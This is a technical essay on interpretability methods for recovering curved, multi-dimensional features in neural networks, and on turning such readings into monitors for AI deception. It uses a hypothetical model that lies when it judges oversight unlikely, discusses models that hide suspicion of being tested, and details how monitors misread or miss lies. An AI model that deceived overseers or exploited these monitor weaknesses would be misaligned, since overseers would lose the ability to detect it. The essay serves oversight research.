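- The group lasso BSF has no fixed k. It multiplies each block's numbers by max(1 − t/‖z_g‖, 0), where t is a learned threshold. With t = 1, a block with norm 3 shrinks to norm 2 without changing direction, and a block with norm 0.8 switches off. Training also adds a penalty on the sum of the norms.

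### Presence and position

A block gives two readings, its norm and its coordinates, whereas an SAE feature gives one. The norm shows whether and how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates show which variety of the concept it is. Because the block's axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues run PCA on its contributions and use the principal components as coordinates. The norm and coordinates correspond roughly to the intensity s and the point φ(θ) in Olah's description of a feature with an inner geometry.

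They are fully separate only for some shapes. On a circle centered at zero, the norm doesn't depend on the angle. On most other curves, the distance from zero changes along the curve, so the norm also depends on position.

In an experiment with the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects with the sun at different heights and angles. They looked for blocks that changed with the light in the same way for every object. The norm of one block closely followed the amount of sunlight on the object, so how strongly the sunlight concept was present and what value it had were largely the same thing. Another block followed the amount of shadow.

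In the image generator SDXL, the team changed a block's position to see what it controlled. They prompted the model for a picture of a pretzel and set one block to different positions it had taken on other images. Each image still showed a pretzel, but with different twists and braids. This is better evidence that the model uses the block than a tidy plot would be, though the team judged the results by looking at the pictures.

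### Recovery, compression and dimension

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial activations made by adding together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence and measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reproduced. The three BSFs had R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, against a theoretical maximum of 0.99. An SAE reached 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best directions as one block contains. The artificial data fit the BSFs' assumptions exactly, so the result shows that training can find the right blocks if those assumptions hold.

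In a real model nobody knows the true shapes, and reconstruction error can't be used to identify the best block size, because larger blocks always reduce it. The team therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits for specifying which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary. They set the accuracy at 80% of variance explained, because DINOv3 could still classify and segment images about as well when they degraded its activations to that level. Estimating depth required about 90%.

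Part of the saving comes from naming a block instead of each of its directions. Choosing 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same 64 directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits.

The Grassmannian BSF described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than an SAE for every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. Its descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla BSF was less clearly successful because its best block size was between one and three, and with blocks of size one it is an SAE.

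Fel and colleagues' average of two to four dimensions per concept is a stable rank, which compares the total variation in a block with the variation along its main direction and so gives little weight to weak directions. They also report effective rank. By that measure, 16-dimensional vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten dimensions, while group lasso blocks used about three. So a concept in DINOv3 typically has a few strong dimensions but may also have several weaker ones, which could include a variable that moves the activation only slightly.

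### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The clearest example of a block that combines scattered features comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described a family of its neurons, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle. Gorton later used an SAE to find features for angles that no neuron covered. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on the same model, and a single block responded to curves at every angle.

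They then studied the path that the block's contribution m traces as a curve turns through a full circle of angles θ. Any such closed path is a sum of harmonics,

m(θ) = constant + Σ (A_ω cos ωθ + B_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

where each A_ω and B_ω is a vector. The first harmonic goes round once per full turn, so it distinguishes all angles. The second goes round twice, so it is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second may explain an old observation that some curve neurons respond twice per full turn.

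Since any closed path can be decomposed into harmonics, the block itself could have introduced the higher ones. To check, the team gave the trained block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic and random noise. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, so the larger shares must come from InceptionV1.

Llama represents numbers in a similar way, using angles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. Both models represent one variable as several loops in different planes, so a tool that looks for a single circle will find only part of the representation.

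### Mixtures and products

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical method, the mixture of factor analysers (MFA). It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and its own local directions. An activation in region k is

a = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the centre of the region, W_k holds its directions, and z gives the position along them. Training adjusts the centres, directions and frequencies of the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the method computes the probability R_k that it came from each region, and these probabilities add up to one. An MFA thus also gives a presence and a position, namely the region and the offset from its centre.

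The team trained MFAs on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000 to 32,000 regions with ten directions per region. Some regions were broad, such as one for films in which the directions separated genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Larger topics such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions.

MFAs also beat a strong supervised method in these language models on five of eight tasks that test how well a method locates the part of an activation that controls an answer. Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the model better than using an SAE feature did, often scoring about twice as high.

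But a mixture can't represent a sum. Suppose that a month contributes (1, 0) to an activation and a temperature contributes (0, 1), so a sentence that mentions both has the activation (1, 1). An MFA with one region for months and one for temperatures treats this activation as coming from only one of them, and its probabilities represent uncertainty about which one. If each region has a probability of one half, the reconstruction is the average, (½, ½), which is half the correct length.

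Adding a region for "month and temperature" would fix this case. But a model that had 100 variables and used five at a time would have about 75 million combinations to cover.

On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, the MFA's R² was only 0.38. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised it to 0.88, but the result is no longer a coherent probabilistic model. The problem matters for monitoring because a quantity like the chance of being checked could influence an AI model in coding, email and many other settings. An MFA could give that quantity a different local direction in each of thousands of regions, and someone would have to work out that the directions all measured the same thing.

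SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, also uses units with several dimensions and scored 0.71 on the same data. Fel and colleagues raised this to 0.85 by allowing negative coordinates and selecting whole blocks by norm. The result supports their view that the principle of block sparsity matters more than the details, because the same two changes help a different architecture.

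Dooms and Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders in 2025. A bilinear feature multiplies two weighted sums of the activation, so it can respond to curved shapes. On the clock face, for example, (u · a)² and (v · a)² add up to r², the block's squared norm, for every month. In principle, a product could also represent the mismatch k · s between a model's actual and claimed knowledge, which no linear probe on k and s can compute. But an autoencoder learns features that help reconstruct activations, and these may not include this product. Fel and colleagues' comparison doesn't include bilinear autoencoders.

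### Blocks that split or merge

In August 2026 Jerpelea and Ananthram published a less favourable test of BSFs. They made artificial data from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a space of 128 dimensions, adding four at a time. Together the shapes need more dimensions than the space has, so they must overlap. The team trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 blocks of three dimensions and compared them with an SAE of the same size, with and without regrouping. The second column of results is for data in which certain shapes tended to occur together.

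| Method | R², shapes occur independently | R², shapes occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, regrouped by the simpler method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Partial correlation is closely related to an Ising coupling, since it also removes the influence of other features. It still worked fairly well when shapes occurred together, but regrouping can still merge two concepts that share a context. Co-occurrence didn't affect the BSF, because it learns its groups during training by reconstructing activations.

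Still, 0.77 is well below 0.93, mainly because some shapes split between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the same BSF ten times from different random starting points. Every shape ended up in a single block at least once, but many of the curved ones split in other runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't help. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every shape split.

The team followed 83 pairs of blocks that each captured part of the same shape. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the shape early in training. Their subspaces overlapped for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. Each block then covered variation that the other missed, so the training objective did not favor removing either. The team say they don't fully understand why this happens.

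A split like this could mislead a monitor. Suppose one block held the clock's direction u and another held v. The norm of the u block would be r |cos θ|, which is zero for March and September, so someone who had found only that block would conclude that no month was present. They also couldn't tell April from August, since both have a cosine of −½.

Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a fix called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block already selected. Two blocks that share a shape then can't both fire, so each has to learn the whole shape, and their subspaces grow more alike. Once the overlap is large enough, the method permanently keeps only the block that has won more often. On the harder data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

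Block size causes the opposite problem. A line needs only one dimension, so a three-dimensional block has room for two more. The team found blocks that held up to three unrelated lines. If a block in a language model held one direction for lying and another for joking, the block's norm alone couldn't distinguish them.

The team tried to solve this by mixing blocks of different sizes, but all four methods they tried failed. With ordinary selection, large blocks were chosen too often because they tend to have larger norms. After a correction for size, one-dimensional blocks were chosen too often. A different assignment of shapes to blocks would have given a lower error, but training couldn't reach it. Moving a shape from one block to another temporarily raises the error, so each shape stays in the block where it first settled.

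These findings are mostly about artificial data. But when the team trained BSFs on DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP, most features were also spread over several blocks, and the team had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Language models and robots

Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language or video would work as poorly as applying an SAE to manifolds. They suggest that structures that are hierarchical or unfold over time may need other tools. A BSF treats each token's activation separately, but a plan or a deception may develop over many tokens.

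*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) nevertheless applied the same principle to language models, with fairly good results. Its version, SASA, also keeps the groups with the largest norms. It adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group, another way to handle concepts of different sizes. In a test with known subspaces, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far too large.

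SASA was trained on the small model GPT-2, with 4,096 groups of six directions, and compared with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption, ten families of concepts | 46.4% | 23.9% |
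| Accuracy at identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to continuous variables. For a concept such as weekday names, the team chose either the one SASA group or up to six SAE features that best detected it, then trained a classifier on them to identify the specific weekday. The SASA group retained much more information about which weekday it was, although both methods could use six directions. The comparison of absorption across families is less even, because it counts a whole group as one unit. But in the first-letter test, the team scored single coordinates for both methods, and SASA still did better.

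The first row means that SASA leaves out 1.3% of what the model needs for its predictions, about four times the SAE's 0.3%. Written descriptions are also less accurate for SASA's groups than for SAE features, probably because one sentence has to cover more variation.

In the larger model Mistral-7B, one SASA group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. Removing the activation's component in a month group's subspace lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86% to 41%, and adding a steering vector for the group raised it from 6% to 79% in other prompts. This shows that the group affects whether the model names a month. Showing that position within the group also matters would require moving the activation around the ring. The team identified eight groups that responded to month names, so the months weren't confined to one.

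These variables are easy cases for language because each has a word that names it, and its value is present at that word. Dalili and Mahdavi tested families such as weekdays, countries and colours, but not deception or goals. They acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it, and that they often had to interpret the groups by hand.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Many of the blocks responded to both images and words. For example, one block in π0.5 responded to pictures of containers and to the words for them, and different containers had different positions within the block.

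The team also trained BSFs with a different objective. Ordinary reconstruction error counts every direction equally, including those that don't affect later layers. If e is the reconstruction error and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the robot's actions with respect to the activation, the error changes that log-probability by about e · g. The alternative objective penalises the average of (e · g)². The resulting BSFs reconstructed activations less accurately but preserved the model's actions better. For monitoring, this could help to separate variables that a model uses from those that are present but unused.

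In 60 trials, the team told a robot to pick up one object and steered it towards another. The robot put the second object in the basket 93% of the time when they steered with blocks and 75% of the time when they steered with SAE features. They used slightly fewer blocks than features, but each block has three coordinates. SAEs did better in another test, which redirected the robot by changing its representation of the image. In new scenes, the chosen SAE features reproduced 97% of the intended effect, compared with 85% for ordinary blocks and 88% for blocks trained with the alternative objective.

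The most interesting result for oversight concerns a block that fires when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. The team used it to find similar moments in the training data, then retrained the model so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.4% of the tokens. When they manually closed the gripper too early, the retrained model took about 13 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3 seconds for the original. (The paper's text gives a larger difference, from fewer trials.) The retrained model still completed ordinary tasks. A block can therefore help trace a behaviour to the training data that produced it. But the team found this block by examining recordings of failed grasps, and an auditor looking for a hidden goal may have no recordings of the model acting on it.

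## Turning a recovered coordinate into a monitor

Block-sparse featurizers and similar tools give an overseer coordinates. Before a coordinate can serve as a monitor, someone has to work out what it measures, decide which values are dangerous, and check that the model uses it. Each step can fail even if the tool has found exactly the right subspace.

### Reading a value with a family of probes

An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights and gives one score. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, extend the idea to quantities that vary along a curve or surface. Their linear field probe has a set of weights Ψ(θ) for every value θ, and the weights change smoothly with the value. For an activation a, the score of the value θ is

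f(a, θ) = a · Ψ(θ)

and the value with the highest score is the reading. On a clock face centred at zero, Ψ(θ) could be cos θ · u + sin θ · v. An activation for March then gets a score of r for March, 0.87r for February and April, and −r for September.

Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this family of weights determines which functions of the value a linear readout can compute. On the clock face, every such function has the form A cos θ + B sin θ + C, so an alarm with a single threshold can pick out only one unbroken stretch of the year. It can fire from June to August, but it can't fire in both March and September without also firing in June or December. A curve that spans more dimensions allows more functions, and therefore more kinds of alarm.

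The probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on the nine means of their bell curves behaved like one such family. Probes for nearby means had similar weights, and the similarity faded smoothly as the means grew further apart. The team could also estimate the weights of a probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, without further training. This result is less certain, because rerunning the released code gives a poorer match than the published one.

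A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 lost accuracy on pairs further along the curve. A probe trained on examples from one end of a scale may therefore fail at the other end. For example, one that distinguishes a 5% chance of being checked from a 10% chance might be useless for distinguishing 60% from 65%. Interpolation can fill small gaps, but a developer still needs labelled examples along the whole range.

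Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids dividing the range into classes. His method searches for functions of the value that a linear probe can predict. Given activations a_i with known values z_i, it chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (f(z_i) − w · a_i − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and wiggly functions. Setting f to zero everywhere would make the error vanish, so f must have mean zero and variance one. The method then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it finds the direction u_k along which the activations vary with each function f_k. The curve is the sum of the terms u_k f_k(z).

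Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of them for training. The function he could predict best was almost the release year itself, but several others could also be read from the activations. He then tried to make the model answer with a chosen year by adding points on the curve to the activation at the end of a work's title. This had some success. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards.

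The year was still about as readable in those later layers as in the middle of the model, but by then the model had presumably copied what it needed to other tokens. A monitor reading the title at layer 25 would report the year correctly, but from activations that no longer affected the answer.

### Where to set the alarm

Suppose a developer can now read p, the chance that somebody will check, from the invented model, which lies when p is below g / (g + l). An alarm set for g = 1 and l = 4 fires when p is below 0.2. If the stakes change to g = 4 and l = 1, the model lies when p is below 0.8, so the alarm misses the lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If p varies evenly from 0 to 1, that is three quarters of the lies. Raising the alarm's threshold to 0.8 would catch them, but at the original stakes it would flag three quarters of the honest runs.

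A monitor that reads all three quantities can instead compute the margin

m = log g − log l − logit p

and fire when m is above zero. This is correct at any stakes, as long as the three readings are.

Getting accurate readings takes many labels. With ten values for each of three quantities, there are 1,000 combinations, which at 50 prompts each means 50,000 prompts. If each quantity contributed separately to the activation, the developer could vary one at a time from a fixed starting point and would need only 28 settings, or 1,400 prompts. But the mean and spread in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment didn't combine additively, so the smaller design may give wrong readings away from the starting point. Modell estimates that even a single quantity might need tens of thousands of examples in the largest models, unless the developer first reduces the number of dimensions.

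(If the border is flat in the model's space, an ordinary linear probe trained at varied stakes makes the three separate readings unnecessary.)

The labels also have to match the model's own estimates. A developer can write in a prompt that inspectors check 30% of reports, but the model may estimate a different rate, or a much lower chance that its own report will be checked. In the bell-curve experiment, the team could compare the model's predictions with the true mean, but there is no comparable check for the model's estimate of its chance of being caught.

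The monitor can also fail if it reads logit p on the wrong scale. Suppose its reading is half the true value, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When g = l, the border is at logit p = 0, which halving doesn't move, so a test at equal stakes would not reveal the error. At g = 1 and l = 4, the monitor would fire only when p was below 0.06 and would miss about 71% of the lies. At g = 4 and l = 1, it would wrongly flag about 71% of honest runs. The developer therefore has to check the scale at several different stakes.

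Random errors also shift the apparent border. If each of the three readings has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52. At g = 1 and l = 4, an error of that size moves the apparent border from p = 0.2 to 0.13 or 0.30. To hold false alarms to 1% of honest runs at the border, the developer would have to raise the limit on m from zero to about 1.2. The monitor would then be more likely to miss than catch a lie with p between 0.07 and 0.2.

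None of this corrects for an incomplete list of quantities. Suppose the model is also reluctant to lie, and lies only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by more than 0.5. At g = 1 and l = 4 it now lies only below p = 0.1, so a perfectly calibrated monitor of the original three quantities raises false alarms between 0.1 and 0.2. Regular errors like these would at least suggest that a quantity was missing.

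### Coordinates without names

A developer who recovers a subspace without labels doesn't know which coordinate is p, because the axes inside a subspace are arbitrary, as they are in a block of a block-sparse featurizer. A method could just as well return log g − logit p and log g + logit p, neither of which has an ordinary name. Even a single coordinate along a curve might be p, logit p or the distance along the curve, since all three put the states in the same order.

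Modell's functions have the same freedom, because rotating them together with their directions leaves the curve unchanged. To make them easier to interpret, he used Varimax, a statistical method that looks for a rotation in which each function is close to zero for most values. The five rotated functions for release dates separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. In a second dataset, of 17,381 places in the United States, many of the 32 rotated functions each picked out a particular state.

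These names are convenient but weak evidence that the model represents time in decades. A method that favors functions close to zero for most values will tend to cut any smooth timeline into stretches, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The rotated functions for dates were also only moderately predictable from the activations, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. The results for places are more interesting, because state borders are irregular and a smooth map wouldn't have to follow them.

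The shape of a manifold can at least rule out some labels for its coordinate. A probability runs from 0 to 1, so a coordinate that forms a closed ring is unlikely to represent one. Tiblias and colleagues' method for comparing lines, rings and clusters could test which shape the manifold has.

A monitor can sometimes work without names for the coordinates it uses. With enough labelled lies at varied stakes, a developer can fit the border between safe and dangerous values in whatever coordinates the tool returns. Names matter most when there are no known lies to learn from, because the developer then has to work out which values are dangerous from what each coordinate means.

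Some newer systems describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activation as input and answer questions about it. Its developers can test it on questions with known answers, but a plausible answer may be a guess based on what the activation reveals about the surrounding text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, one model describes the activation without being asked a question, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original provides a built-in check on the description.

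That reconstruction test is weak for the quantities that matter here. If a coordinate accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, a description can leave it out and lose at most 0.1% in reconstruction. A sharper test would be to change "a check is unlikely" to "a check is about 60% likely" in the description and see whether the rebuilt activation moves to the right point on the curve. If it moved somewhere else, the words would be carrying information in a way that readers can't rely on.

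Ordinary language is also coarse. Chances of 15% and 25% are both "unlikely", but when g = 1 and l = 4, the model lies at 15% and is honest at 25%. These systems therefore seem better for suggesting what a coordinate might be than for setting a limit on it.

### When almost any explanation fits

Researchers usually check whether a model uses a coordinate by intervening on it. In one common test, they write down a simple algorithm that they think the network follows, with an intermediate variable such as the margin m. They run the algorithm on one input but set the variable to the value it has for a second input. Then they make the same swap in the network. They use a reversible map to convert the activations for each input into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They copy those coordinates from the run on the second input into the run on the first, convert back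 to activations, and let the network finish. If the network's answers match the algorithm's over many pairs of inputs, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

The test needs limits on the map, even when the representation is curved and a curved map seems natural. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such limits, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, which makes the test almost meaningless. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer. A flexible enough map can then recognise both inputs and pick an activation that gives the required answer. Such a map is in effect a huge lookup table, and it performs the computation that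 the researchers attribute to the network.

An unrestricted map would undermine the distinction between model A, which sets a flag before it lies, and model B, which uses the margin directly, because either model could then fit either description.

The problem also appears in practice. The team trained maps on small networks whose task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both didn't. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. They repeated this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm identifies the order of the names and answers "Juana". Only the two largest models learned this task, but the curved maps could align the algorithm with all the models, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random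 weights.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that the maps exist, not that anyone could learn them from limited data. The maps failed when the team trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, which suggests that testing on unfamiliar cases can expose a lookup table. The reply is incomplete, because the same maps worked on new sentences with familiar names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. If a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping exists between the system's states and the computation's states, then almost everything computes almost anything. They argue that questions about implementation are best explored through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a curved map is acceptable if it lets a researcher predict what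 the network will do in new situations, which is also what a monitor needs.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and their score improved roughly as the model's own ability did. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. It would also rule out the curved variables that the test was meant to examine.

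### Linear maps can mislead too

A year later, some of the same researchers showed that linear maps aren't safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions: one that distinguishes the inputs but plays no part in the task, and one that changes the output.

We can write an activation as (d, s), its coordinates along two such directions at right angles. d records whether a prompt mentions surveillance, and the model never uses it to decide whether to lie. s controls whether the model lies. One prompt gives (−1, 0) and another gives (1, 0). A researcher proposes that the variable lies along the diagonal between the two axes, and copies its value from the second prompt into the first. This adds (1, 1) to the first activation, giving (0, 1). The behaviour changes because s has changed, but it looks as if the model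 responded to surveillance.

The team found real examples. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which no competent model of English would do. A case involving addition in Llama-3.1-8B was more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed the variable being tested, which is whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, the test copies "no carry" from 18 + 11, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map in a two-dimensional plane passed this test. But the model hardly needed that plane for addition, since removing it entirely lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at about 99.1%.

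Removing a subspace is therefore a useful second check, although a model can sometimes compensate for the loss. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku passes this check, since erasing six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks. Sutter and colleagues also suggest moving activations all over the plane and recording the output at each point. If the model really uses a variable such as the subject's number, prompts with a singular subject should already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. In the parasitic cases, the prompts differed along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one.

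Block-based tools have a related problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A block could therefore pass the test for "chance of being checked" even though another block represents that quantity.

These results suggest demanding tests for a monitor of the lying rule. The developer should fit the readings on some stakes and some ranges of p, then test them on others, including values between and beyond those used for fitting. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights and on a control task with shuffled labels. As the developer raises the model's estimate of p, the model should stop lying at the value its stakes imply, and removing the coordinate should make its decisions insensitive to the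 chance of a check.

A monitor can still be useful without passing all of these tests. A coordinate that the model doesn't use may indicate lying correctly in every case the developer has seen. But the developer then has little reason to expect it to stay accurate after further training or on a new kind of task.

### Measuring curvature and distance

Before doing all this, a developer might want to know whether a straight direction would be good enough. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a diagnostic, the ratio

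R = distance along the manifold / straight-line distance

which is 1 if the manifold is flat. On the clock face, R is about 1.01 for neighbouring months and π/2, or 1.57, for opposite ones. The team estimated the ratio on activations from prompts about self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Many pairs of activations had ratios well above 1, and the four datasets differed. These are among the few measurements of this kind on traits that matter for safety.

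The numbers are hard to interpret, however. The team measured distance along the manifold with a group of autoencoders, using a measure that lengthens distances where the autoencoders disagree. A flat region can therefore look curved if it has too few examples for them to agree. Also, as the paper defines the ratio, the numerator reflects lengths in activation space, while the denominator is a distance between the autoencoders' compressed codes. If decoding tripled every length, the ratio would be 3 even on a flat surface.

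Curvature also matters more for steering than for reading. On artificial data, Raval and colleagues' curved steering method consistently beat straight-line steering only when curvature was high. But Sarfati and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can still separate two classes of points on a surface twisted like a spiral staircase. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a steering vector, but it is weak evidence about whether a linear alarm will work, which depends on the shape of the boundary between the classes.

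Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, measure distance by what activations do to the output. They use the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of answer probabilities p and q is

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

The distance between two output distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The method trains an encoder so that straight-line distances between its codes match these output distances, then steers along the shortest paths that the encoder implies. It requires a list of answers, such as the seven weekdays, but doesn't require anyone to label individual prompts or specify in advance whether the answers form a ring or a line.

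In Llama 3.1 8B, the method reliably produced the target answer for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Its paths stayed closer to the model's ordinary behaviour than the other methods' paths did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. So it is least dependable when there are many possible values, the case closest to a continuous quantity. Oozeer and colleagues don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since their data are a few hundred facts, each in about 21 wordings.

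Output distance could help separate variables that a model uses from those that are merely present. If two activations are far apart but always lead to the same answers, the difference between them doesn't matter for those answers. But the method only detects differences that change the probability of an answer on the list, so it might miss a plan that will affect the model's behaviour only several steps later.

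### Suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is the nearest practical case. This suspicion is plausibly a matter of degree, and developers already try to measure it. A 2026 proposal treats it as a belief manifold, like the mean of the bell curves. The model would update its suspicion as evidence arrived, and its activations would move along a curve.

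Researchers could test this by writing the same task in many versions, from an ordinary customer's request to an obvious benchmark question. They could train field probes on some versions and check whether interpolated probes work on the versions in between. They could then move activations along the curve and see whether the model's behaviour changes gradually while its other beliefs stay the same.

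The bell-curve experiments suggest that a conversation's history would affect the monitor's readings. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the listed numbers back and forth between two values, the model adapted faster at later switches than at early ones. A model that had already seen several disguised tests might likewise become suspicious sooner, so a developer should calibrate the readings on long conversations as well as short ones.

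Labels are again the main obstacle, since nobody knows how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. If researchers label each prompt by how much it looks like a test to them, the probe may learn to detect the wording of tests instead of the model's belief.

Goodfire's monitor for evaluation awareness avoids these problems by using output logits, the scores from which a model picks its next token. This requires no theory of features, because the monitor can use the scores whether they come from concepts or from parameters. One way to build such a monitor is to add up, at each point in the model's written reasoning, the probability of words that would begin a remark about being tested. Suppose the model could make such a remark at 20 points, with a probability of 0.5% at each. About 90% of transcripts would contain no remark, so a person reading one would probably notice nothing, but the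 monitor would still measure the 0.5% at each point.

The output scores measure the model's tendency to mention a test, which isn't the same as suspecting one. A model trained not to talk about tests could have very low scores and still behave differently when it recognised one. The scores are therefore most useful alongside an internal reading. Developers could use them as rough labels to train a field probe while the model still talks freely about tests, then watch for cases where the probe's reading stays high but the scores fall.

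An auditor could also use a graded reading to plot misbehaviour against suspicion. If a model misbehaved in 1% of runs at a reading of 0.8 and in 3% at 0.4, a straight line through those points would predict 5% with no suspicion. That prediction would be badly wrong if the model's behaviour changed suddenly below some level, as it does under the lying rule, so the auditor would still need tests realistic enough to produce low readings.
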